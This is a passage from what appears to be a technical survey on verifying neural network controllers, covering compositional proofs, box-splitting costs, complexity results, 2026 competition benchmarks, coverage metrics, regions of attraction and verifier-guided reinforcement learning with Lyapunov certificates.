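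One remedy is to break a long run into short ones. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for a simulated racing car that steers by lidar. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. For each kind, they proved that a car entering through a small region leaves through a region that fits inside the next segment's entry region. The error therefore never builds up over more than one segment, and the proofs cover tracks of any length made from these segments. But the entry region is narrow. Before some enlargement for the proofs, it was 8 centimetres wide and allowed only one speed, 2.4 metres per second.

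Verifying even a single turn took a lot of computation. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting region for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took about 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. Only about 5% of that time was spent on the network. Much of the difficulty came from the lidar, because a beam can hit different walls from different states in the same reachable set, and the verifier then has to follow each case separately. The 120-degree turns took nearly twice as long as the 90-degree ones because they have more open space, which produces more cases, and because the network has to steer harder, which magnifies the approximation error.

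### Splitting in many dimensions

Smaller starting boxes reduce the error, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for the car, which has two variables, and 10¹² for a drone with 12. At a million boxes a second, checking the drone's boxes would take about 12 days. If every side were halved, there would be 4,096 times as many boxes, and the computation would take about 130 years.

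The racing car shows how much one extra variable can add to the work of verification. Its controller acts only every tenth of a second, so the car may be up to 25 centimetres into a new segment before the controller can respond. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, but including it raised the number to 1,000.

Good verifiers avoid much of this growth by splitting only where they need to. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, 6 of the 12 state variables start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach split only four of the other six and needed 1,024 pieces. How much this helps depends on the problem, and Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of pieces is still exponential in the worst case.

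### Passing close to an obstacle

The number of pieces also depends on how close the machine comes to danger. If a robot passes 10 centimetres from an obstacle, an error of 15 centimetres in the reachable set is enough to prevent a proof.

Suppose the error is 80 centimetres for the full starting box and shrinks in proportion to the sides of the box. If a controller stays just over 40 centimetres from the obstacle, the verifier can prove it safe by splitting each axis into two parts, which makes 16 boxes with four axes. If a controller stays just over 10 centimetres away, the verifier needs eight parts per axis, or 4,096 boxes. Neither controller hits the obstacle, but the one that passes closer is probably faster, so a reward for speed can favour the controller that is harder to verify.

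### What complexity theory rules out

Better software can reduce all these demands, but every verifier has limits. Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also provide a quick way to solve every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A single ReLU unit can then check a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

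1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. To prove that the sum never reaches n, a verifier has to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

Network inputs are real numbers, however, so the proof must also exclude values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original construction did not. They fixed it with two ReLU units that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. These results concern the search for a counterexample. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the corresponding hardness result for verification itself, even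 for two-layer networks.

The ReLU units make the question difficult. Without them, the network would be linear and the question would be a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but k ReLU units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear program. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Yet Katz and colleagues needed an average of only about 37,000 splits per network in the 41 cases where they proved that the "clear of conflict" score stays within its limit. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it is little guide to how hard a particular controller is to verify.

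If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hardness means that no method solves every case of verification in polynomial time. It does not show that verification takes exponential time, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Researchers used to get stronger bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) used it to argue that simply enumerating the linear pieces of a network is close to the best possible method. For a network with d inputs and a fixed number of layers, the enumeration time grows like the number of units raised to a power proportional to d.

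The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, when OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than the hypothesis allows. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. The time bounds of Froese and colleagues relied on the hypothesis, so they are no longer supported, and nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. Froese and colleagues also have hardness results that rest on a different assumption, which the refutation leaves open. Under that assumption, no algorithm can confine the effect of d to a factor that is independent of the network's size.

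OpenAI's algorithm will not make verifiers faster, at least not directly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Many controllers use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU, and even less is certain about verifying them. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), exact verification of such networks is decidable if the logical theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable, which was an open question at the time. If the verifier is allowed a small error, the problem is NP-complete.

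Proofs about whole runs of the closed loop face a more basic obstacle. Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that exact reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. This means no program can correctly decide, for every such system, whether it ever reaches a given state, because a hybrid system can simulate any computer program, and no program can decide in general whether another will ever stop.

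This theorem covers a very broad class of systems and runs of unlimited length. Limiting the length of the runs can make the problem decidable. If the physics is piecewise linear, for example, the verifier can chain one copy of the controller per step, along with the physics, into one large network. Fifty steps with a 300-unit controller give 15,000 units, plus those for the physics, and checking that network is decidable in principle. For general hybrid systems, a verifier can still over-approximate the reachable set instead of computing it exactly, but no verifier can be both sound and complete for all such systems.

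### The 2026 competition results

The closed-loop competition shows fairly well what current tools can do. Besides CORA and CROWN-Reach, the entrants were JuliaReach, which also uses Taylor models, and immrax, which is based on interval analysis. Each of the 12 benchmarks specifies a controller, a model of the physics, a set of starting states and a property to check, and some have several variants.

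| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s, 50 decisions | proved |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s, 10 or 20 decisions | proved for all three controllers |
| Simplified car | 4 | 10 s, 50 decisions | proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s, 10 decisions | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s, 20 decisions | proved |
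| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s, 20 decisions | one controller proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s, 20 decisions | refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s, 30 decisions | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 decisions | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 decisions | unknown |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s, 30 decisions | proved for both controllers |
| Cart-pole balancing | 4 | 10 s, 500 decisions | proved only on a smaller starting set |

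The number of variables is a poor predictor of difficulty in these benchmarks. Two tools proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe, but the two benchmarks without a full solution have only four variables each. In cart-pole balancing, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors pass through the loop 500 times. At the end, the cart's position and the pole's angle must be within 0.001 of their targets. CORA proved this property for a smaller starting box, with each side cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

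In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to prove this property to the limit's curved shape. Another likely cause is that the spacecraft can start very close to the limit. In the corner of the starting set nearest the target, it may move at up to 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after the range of starting velocities was halved, which reduced the top starting speed to 0.198 metres per second.

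The tools' results also differ widely on the same problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting box with sides a hundredth as long. Because six variables vary, that box has a trillionth of the original volume.

How a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to steer around an obstacle between it and its goal. The organisers supplied one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained on small sets of states instead of single points. The task and starting set were the same for both, but CORA needed 412 seconds for the first controller and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

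None of these controllers has more than a thousand neurons. The tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. The competition deliberately kept its benchmarks unchanged, so the results may not show progress on larger problems.

### Telling the three situations apart

An engineer who has no proof should first look for a counterexample. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If one of them violates the property, CORA repeats that run with reachable sets, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. Trying extreme states can also help. JuliaReach started the airplane with every varying quantity at its highest value and found a violation within seven control steps.

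The engineer must then find out whether a different controller could have avoided the violation. For a system with two or three variables, the engineer can approximate the losing set on a grid. With more variables, it is easier to try an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, from the counterexample. If the manoeuvre avoids the violation, the state is not a losing state and the controller is at fault. If it fails, the state is certainly losing only when no other action could have done better, as with full braking in the car example. The airplane's counterexample starts with all three angles exactly at their permitted limit, so an engineer would want to check this before retraining the network.

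If the search finds no counterexample, a second verifier may settle whether the property holds. CORA returned "unknown" for one of the double pendulum controllers, but CROWN-Reach proved the property with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72, so the property was true and CORA's bounds were too loose. The verifiers must check the same loop. Immrax refuted the single pendulum property that the other three tools proved, because it models a network that updates its command continuously, while the others model one that updates it every 0.05 seconds.

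If splitting the boxes further keeps shrinking the unresolved region, the bounds were probably too loose. If some part stays unresolved however small the boxes get, it probably contains states where the property fails or only just holds, so it is a good place to search again for a counterexample.

Sometimes it remains unknown whether a property holds. In the docking benchmark, simulations suggest that the controller is correct, and the property probably holds by a small margin. But simulations also missed some of the ACAS Xu collisions, so the docking controller could still violate the property somewhere between the simulated runs.

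## Coverage of the input space: what is counted and how

When a verifier can't prove a property for the whole input space, it has often proved it for part of that space. A coverage figure gives the size of that part. But researchers use "coverage" for several quantities, so a figure such as 90% means little unless you know what they counted and what they divided it by.

### Proved, sampled and true shares

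Write Vol for the volume of a set of inputs, which for a box is the product of its side lengths. Three shares of the input space X matter most:

violation rate = Vol(inputs where the property is false) / Vol(X)

certified coverage = Vol(inputs where the verifier has proved the property) / Vol(X)

empirical coverage = (sampled inputs where the property held) / (all sampled inputs)

The true safe share is 1 minus the violation rate. A sound verifier never proves a false property, so

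certified coverage ≤ 1 − violation rate

Certified coverage is therefore a lower bound on the true safe share. It can rise when the verifier runs on a faster computer, even if the controller stays the same. Empirical coverage can be above or below the true share. If the samples are independent and uniform over X, it is an estimate with an error bar. More samples shorten the error bar but do not make the estimate a proof.

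The small network from earlier, y = p − 2q, shows the difference. As x goes from 0 to 2, y rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The property y ≤ 0.9 fails for x between 0.9 and 1.1, which is 0.2 out of 2, so the violation rate is 10%. If the range of x is split into 8 equal boxes, interval bounds prove the property on 5 of them, a certified coverage of 62.5%. With 16 boxes, they prove it on 13, or 81.25%. Interval bounds can also prove that the property fails throughout a box, if the lower bound on y is above 0.9.

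| Equal boxes | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 81.25% | 0% | 18.75% |
| 32 | 84.4% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 88.3% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| 1,024 | 89.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

Certified coverage approaches 90% and cannot exceed it. The boxes proved unsafe give an upper bound on the true safe share, which with 1,024 boxes must lie between 89.7% and 90.1%. A thousand random samples would give an estimate near 90%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points.

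Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range of this kind when some inputs are more likely than others. They use samples to locate the border between safe and unsafe inputs, divide the space with regression trees, and refine the more probable regions first.

A paper should report the undecided share separately. If it reports only that 60% of a space is proved safe, the other 40% could be dangerous or merely hard to verify. Akinwande and colleagues describe a closed-loop benchmark on which Cai, Fan and Bak divided the state space into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations per cell to find failures, and then tried to prove safe the cells where they found none. For one controller with a convolutional network, 3,868 cells, or 38.7% of the space, were neither shown to fail nor proved safe.

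Software testers use "coverage" in a different sense, usually to mean the share of an ordinary program's code that the tests have executed. Neuron coverage is the equivalent for neural networks, the share of units that at least one test input activates. In the small network, the single test x = 1.5 activates both p and q, so neuron coverage is 100%. The test passes with an output of 0.5, but the property is false on a tenth of the range. High neuron coverage may help a tester find varied inputs, but it is not evidence about the share of inputs that are safe.

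### Counting violations exactly

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies how to compute the violation rate exactly. It treats the input space as a fine grid, so that the number of violations is finite, and divides the number of violating points by the total number of points.

Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier and asks it two questions about a box:

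1. Does the box contain an input that violates the property? If not, the whole box is safe.
2. Does the box contain an input that satisfies the property? If not, the whole box is unsafe.

If a box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes. In a worked example with two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the network violates its property at 8,951 of 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

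The algorithm needs the grid in order to stop. In the small network with y ≤ 0.9, even a perfect verifier always has two mixed boxes left after the first cut, one around 0.9 and one around 1.1, because repeated halving never places an edge exactly at those values. The algorithm also needs a complete verifier, because the count of violations can come out too high if the verifier sometimes fails to answer.

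Exact counting takes a lot of computation even for tiny networks. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took 196 to 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

A better algorithm might be faster, but probably not fast in every case, because the problem is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as the choices of true and false that satisfy a 3-SAT puzzle. The previous section described a network that encodes such a puzzle, with each violation corresponding to exactly one solution. Anyone who could count violations quickly could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT puzzle, and hence solve every problem in #P. The theorem concerns counts on a grid because those violations are isolated points with no volume. The 2026 paper *Security Properties of Neural Networks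 as Decision Problems* predicts that the counting versions of several other network properties are also #P-complete, but does not prove it.

Counting violations is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because the count shows whether there are any. Unless P equals NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the count to within a constant factor. Such an algorithm would have to return zero exactly when there are no violations, so it would also solve the verification problem.

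### Estimating the violation rate

CountingProVe, a randomised method from the same paper, avoids the full count. It samples violations and cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining piece is small enough for the exact algorithm to count. After s cuts, it multiplies the number of violations in that piece by 2ˢ.

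Each cut keeps any given violation with probability one half, so the result is correct on average, even if the cuts are uneven. The result of a single run can still be far too high. CountingProVe multiplies each result by 2^(−β) and keeps the smallest from t runs. One reduced result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β), and all t of them do with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%, so the smallest result is a lower bound on the violation rate with more than 99% confidence. Running the method on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

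The method took 42 minutes to return a range of 19.7% to 22.6% for a two-input network with a true violation rate of 20.78%. It took about four hours to return a range of 0.45% to 5.01% for one network on the ACAS Xu property about distant, slower intruders.

Plain sampling did much better on what appears to be the same problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran a million random inputs through that network in 0.6 seconds and found that the property held on 99.25% of them. The violation rate is therefore about 0.75%, to within 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence.

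This does not contradict the hardness results. Sampling measures a share to within a fixed margin, and for n samples and a true share s the 95% error bar is about

± 2·√(s(1 − s)/n)

The accuracy of a sampled estimate does not depend on the number of input variables, so a million samples estimate the share of violating inputs as well for a drone with 12 state variables as for a car with two. But it is hard to estimate the number of violating inputs to within a constant factor when violations may be extremely rare or absent.

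### What a run of successes can show

If the true violation rate is q, the probability that n independent samples contain no violations is (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 3/n, that is about e⁻³, or 5%. So if n samples contain no violations, the violation rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten million samples without a violation give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% raises the bound to about 14/n.

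The bound is strong, but a failing region can still be wide. With two variables, a cube of failing inputs one tenth as wide as the input space along each axis fills 1% of the space, and about 300 random samples have a 95% chance of hitting it. With 12 variables, such a cube fills 10⁻¹² of the space. Ten million samples would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it, and a 95% chance would require about 3 trillion samples, or 35 days at a million samples a second.

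A controller with 12 input variables can fail everywhere in a cube spanning a tenth of each variable's range, yet pass ten million tests and satisfy the statistical bound. A proof over the whole input space would rule out such a cube, but with this many variables it may require dividing the space into too many boxes to be practical.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that some trained controllers had violations concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss. These regions moved unpredictably during training. The study trained thousands of controllers for a grid game and for robot navigation, and used a tool called ProVe to divide the input space into safe and unsafe parts by interval propagation and repeated splitting. ProVe over-approximates the unsafe part, so it overestimates the violation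 rate.

The 3/n rule also holds only if nobody has used the samples to improve the controller. If an engineer retrains a controller on its failures and then tests it on the same inputs, a perfect score may only show that it has learned those inputs. The engineer has to finish changing the controller before drawing new samples.

### Mapping the safe and unsafe regions

Sampling estimates what fraction of the input space is unsafe, but to repair a controller, an engineer also needs to know where the unsafe inputs are. Several tools therefore return a list of regions by computing or approximating a preimage, the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Nearly all of these tools check step-wise properties, so "safe" here refers only to the network's immediate output.

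PREMAP (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) uses linear bounds like those in alpha,beta-CROWN. It repeatedly splits the input domain and uses the bounds to find a part of each piece that must lie inside the preimage (*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, 2025).

The small network shows how this differs from proving a single yes-or-no property. The linear bound on the whole range was

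y ≤ (1 − 2α)·x + 2α

The slope α = 0.5, which proved y ≤ 1.2, cannot prove y ≤ 0.9 at any x, because it gives a bound of 1 everywhere. But α = 0 gives y ≤ x, which proves the property for x up to 0.9, and α = 1 gives y ≤ 2 − x, which proves it for x from 1.1 upwards. Both bounds are valid, so together they certify the full 90% without any splits. A tool for measuring coverage should therefore choose its bounds to enlarge the proved volume, as PREMAP does.

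If the proved regions fill 88% of X, the property holds on at least 88% of X. This certified share is a proved lower bound, so it needs no confidence level. Zhang and colleagues give a sound and complete algorithm for checking whether a property holds on at least a given share of inputs.

ε-ProVe, introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, replaces the bounds with samples. It runs 3,500 random inputs from a box through the network. If all of them are safe it labels the box safe, if all are unsafe it labels the box unsafe, and otherwise it splits the box. For up to 10,000 boxes, this guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each "safe" box is actually unsafe. The total area it labels safe is therefore not quite certified coverage.

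For the ACAS Xu network above, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 safe regions that cover 97.47% of the space, while the safe share estimated from samples was 99.25%. For another network, it labelled the entire space safe after a single round of samples, which was correct but required a formal verifier to confirm.

There is also a theoretical guarantee on how much of the safe area ε-ProVe finds. If the safe area consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times the smallest side length that the tool uses, it finds at least

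((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of that area, where d is the number of input variables. For k = 10, this is 64% with two variables but only 7% with 12. The tool may do much better than that in practice, but the guarantee itself is of little use for a drone.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that tries to describe the preimage with fewer regions. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to separate those inside the preimage from those outside. Each branch of a tree ends in a box. RF-ProVe takes the boxes whose labelled inputs are all inside the preimage, draws new samples from them, and discards any box in which a new sample falls outside the preimage.

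The number of new samples follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Being 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of one box is correct requires ln(0.001)/ln(0.995), or about 1,380 samples. Twice as many would be enough for 1,000 candidate boxes at once. On the lunar lander task, the new samples reduced the incorrect share of the result from 3.54% to 0.3% and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

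### The comparison in the 2026 survey

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the three tools using the results from the RF-ProVe paper. VCAS is a vertical collision avoidance system, and in Dubins rejoin an aircraft has to join another in formation. The table adds the coverage targets and the number of regions from the original paper.

| Task | Target | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
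| VCAS | 90% | 90.8%, 15 regions, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 122 regions, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 15 regions, 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75% | 75.5%, 66 regions, 32 s | 76.5%, 72 regions, 2 s | 76.8%, 22 regions, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75% | 75.1%, 97 regions, 85 s | 76.5%, 440 regions, 12 s | 75.6%, 42 regions, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 90% | 78.7%, 1,002 regions, 656 s | 85.0%, 4,929 regions, 260 s | 90.1%, 136 regions, 66 s |

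It would be easy to misread these percentages as certified coverage. The survey defines coverage here as the share of the unsafe region that the tool found:

coverage of the unsafe region = Vol(unsafe inputs found) / Vol(all unsafe inputs)

A coverage figure of 90% is compatible with any violation rate. If 5% of the input space is unsafe and a tool finds 90% of that, it has located 4.5% of the space and missed 0.5%. In the original experiments, the tools looked for regions where a network selects a particular action, such as one of the two pushes in cart-pole, and these regions were not obviously unsafe.

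Most of the percentages are also just above their targets because each tool stops once it estimates that it has reached its target. Time and the number of regions are more informative. On VCAS, an exact method needed 131 regions and 6,352 seconds to find everything. On Dubins rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target, while ε-ProVe ran into memory problems.

PREMAP has zero error in this comparison because it proves every region it returns. Its coverage percentage is still an estimate, because the exact volume of the whole preimage is unknown. All three tools estimated coverage from 10,000 samples, so a figure near 90% has an error bar of at least 0.6 percentage points. RF-ProVe's 90.08% on Dubins rejoin is therefore not firm evidence that it covered more than 90% of the preimage.

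ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe return some incorrect inputs, up to 0.5% of the result. How much this matters depends on the use. In a map of safe regions, an incorrect input is a dangerous one labelled safe. In a map of unsafe regions, it is only a false alarm. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such a map to find training examples and checks every sampled state before using it. False alarms then waste a few samples, but violations outside the map go uncorrected.

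### Choosing the denominator

Certified coverage, as defined above, is a fraction of the whole box X, so it depends on how the engineer chooses X. In the braking example, a collision is unavoidable from 30% of the states. If the engineer extends the range of gaps from 100 metres to 1,000, that share falls to 3%, although neither the car nor the controller has changed. Coverage also rises, because nearly all the added states are easy to certify.

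Coverage can also be measured as a share of the winnable states, meaning those outside the losing set. The gentle controller in the braking example is safe on 62.5% of the box, which is 89% of the winnable states. The second figure is a fairer measure of the controller, since no training could make it safe in the losing set. But it requires computing the losing set, which is rarely possible with many variables.

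Some states are also safe whichever controller is in use. Over a horizon of 2 seconds, a car that never brakes avoids a collision from 70% of the box, and a car that always brakes fully avoids one from 79%, so braking changes the outcome in only 9% of the box. A certified coverage of 70% could come entirely from states where the network makes no difference. Akinwande and colleagues resolve undecided cells in the benchmark above by counting a cell as safe if its clearance exceeds the distance the machine could travel under the most adversarial controller. This proves that the cell is safe, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

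The shape of the box also affects coverage, especially with many variables. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it. The corresponding ball fills 31% of the box in four dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in 12. So a round region of safe states can reach every face of a drone's state box and still have coverage close to zero.

For controllers that have to settle at a target, researchers often divide by a simulated region of attraction instead. They simulate the closed loop from many starting states and keep those from which it converges. The resulting percentage is the share of this region that the certificate covers, so it does not measure how good the controller is. A controller that converges from only a tenth of the box would score 100% if its certificate covered that whole tenth.

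### Two studies of regions of attraction

Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) report coverage of this kind in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*. They study controllers that steer a unicycle robot along a circle or a wavy path, and a quadrotor around a circle in a vertical plane. The controllers are formulas, and the neural network only estimates the region of attraction. The formulas break down in some states, such as when the unicycle has zero speed, so the estimate must also exclude any run that gets too close to them.

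The estimate has two layers. Interval branch and bound verifies an inner region, and samples test a larger outer region that the network has learned. To get a denominator, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar simulated the loop from 50,000 states spread across each box. Multiplying their coverage figures by the simulated region's share of the box gives the fourth column of this table:

| Case | Simulated region, share of box | Estimate, share of simulated region | Estimate, share of box | Verified layer, share of simulated region |
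|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 84.8% | 72.0% | 61% | 6.4% |
| Unicycle, wavy path | 95.0% | 83.4% | 79% | 1.1% |
| Quadrotor | 56.2% | 19.1% | 11% | 0.0% |

The main result for the circle is 72% coverage, but only 6.4% comes from the verified layer. For the quadrotor, the verified layer is negligible and the rest of the coverage is empirical. The paper describes even the inner layer as "verified, not proved", because the check relies on the accuracy of a software library for mathematical functions.

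The evidence for the outer layer is nevertheless strong. After finalizing the estimates, Malik and colleagues simulated a million new samples from each box. In each box, they found one state that lay inside an estimate but failed to converge safely. With 99.9999% confidence, such states fill at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the box. Each quadrotor estimate fills only about a tenth of its box, so the failing share of the estimate itself could be nearly ten times as large.

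They also ran a test that takes less computation, which checks whether the learned function decreases along a short stretch of each run. They note that a bound on the states that fail this test does not bound the states that fail to converge. Runs from a much larger set of starting states can pass through one small region where the function does not decrease, and that region can undermine the convergence argument for all of them.

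In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) use a count of grid points for training. A point counts only if the Lyapunov function decreases there and at every other grid point where its value is equal or lower, so a single point near the target where the function does not decrease can disqualify most of the grid. Violations between grid points do not affect the count, so after training they use a solver to check the condition on the continuous domain.

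Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a neural controller together with its Lyapunov function. The method takes its name from a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction with an equation. They accept a result under one of three verification schemes, which differ greatly in strength:

- Formal verification proves the Lyapunov condition throughout the claimed region, apart from a small set around the target.
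- An empirical attack uses gradients to search for a state that violates the condition, and succeeds as verification if it finds none.
- Trajectory sampling simulates runs from random states in the region and checks that they converge.

All the systems with two state variables passed formal verification, as did a cart-pole with four state variables. Three systems with six variables passed only the attack and the sampling, although the verifier could prove for one of them that a smaller set is invariant. A quadrotor with 12 variables passed only the sampling.

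The same controller can pass under one scheme and fail under another. When Li and colleagues stopped the cart-pole training after the first of its two stages, every controller passed the trajectory test, but none passed the attack test or formal verification. After the second stage, which trains on counterexamples, every controller passed all three.

The study reports the volume of each region instead of its share of a box, partly because the training box grows as the controller improves. The cart-pole region fills less than 1% of its final box, but its volume is about 330 times that of the best earlier result. Volume ratios, however, grow quickly with the number of variables. One six-variable region has about 150,000 times the volume of the previous best, which corresponds to about seven times the width along each axis.

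For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs all converged. By the 3/n rule, we can say with 95% confidence that runs fail to converge from at most about 3 in a million states of the claimed region. But longer attacks often found states that violate the Lyapunov condition, so this Lyapunov function cannot prove that the controller works from every state in the region, although it may.

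## Verifier-guided reinforcement learning with counterexamples

The cart-pole controllers at the end of the previous section passed formal verification only after a second stage of training that used counterexamples. That stage is an example of verifier-guided reinforcement learning, in which the verifier's results change what the controller trains on or the loss it minimises.

### The loop and its objective

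The general procedure is a loop:

1. Train the controller.
2. Run the verifier on it, and stop if it finds a proof.
3. Feed the verifier's result back into training.
4. Repeat until there is a proof or the time budget runs out.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward subject to the multi-step property that no run starting in X₀ may enter A, the set of states to avoid, within the horizon T. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu (2023) separate the reward from the requirement in this way, and also require every run to end in a goal region.

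A verifier can return three kinds of information about a failure, and each enters training at a different place:

| Result | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| a point | a crash from a gap of 45 metres at 20 metres per second | a new starting state or training example |
| a region | a box of states that the verifier could not prove safe | more samples from the box, or a finer grid there |
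| a bound | the computed clearance may be as low as −0.3 metres | a loss for training to reduce |

The gently braking car from earlier shows how adding counterexamples to training can change which controller earns the higher reward. From a gap of 45 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, gentle braking needs 50 metres and full braking needs 40, so the controller could have avoided the crash by braking fully. With a penalty of one point for full braking and 1,000 for a crash, gentle braking earns the higher average reward as long as such states are rare in training. If the engineer adds counterexamples until one run in 100 starts in such a state, always braking gently loses 10 points per run on average and always braking fully loses one, so the safer controller now earns more under the same reward function.

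Training on a counterexample helps only if a better action exists. The gentle controller crashes from 37.5% of the box, and 30% of the box is the losing set, the states from which every controller crashes. Training on four out of five randomly drawn counterexamples would therefore achieve nothing. If the engineer doesn't exclude the losing set from the requirement, the loop can never end in a proof.

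### Training a controller and its certificate together

Many researchers train two networks, the controller and a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, in a loop with the verifier. This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). If the certificate's inequality fails at some state, training can change either network to fix the violation.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a spacecraft that must dock with another. As in the competition's docking benchmark, the speed limit falls as the spacecraft nears its target, but here the spacecraft starts within a few metres of the target.

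Ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results on this task. The team trained networks of seven sizes and simulated 4,000 runs of each. A network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 units did both in every run. For the proofs, the team chose a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30, because small networks are easier to verify.

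With the constants that the team used, the certificate V has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ 1.00001 at every unsafe state
- from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ 1, V falls by at least 0.0000001 in one step

A run starts with V at most 1 and V only falls, so the run never enters an unsafe state. V has a lowest value on the bounded region where the run stays, so it can't fall forever, and the run must reach the goal. The guarantee has no time limit, but it gives only a loose bound on when the spacecraft will dock. If V can range from 0 to 1, the conditions allow docking to take 10 million steps, while most of the simulated controllers took between 50 and 60.

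The loss adds up the violations of these conditions at sampled states. In simplified form, it is

average of max(0, V(x) − 1 + margin) over starting states

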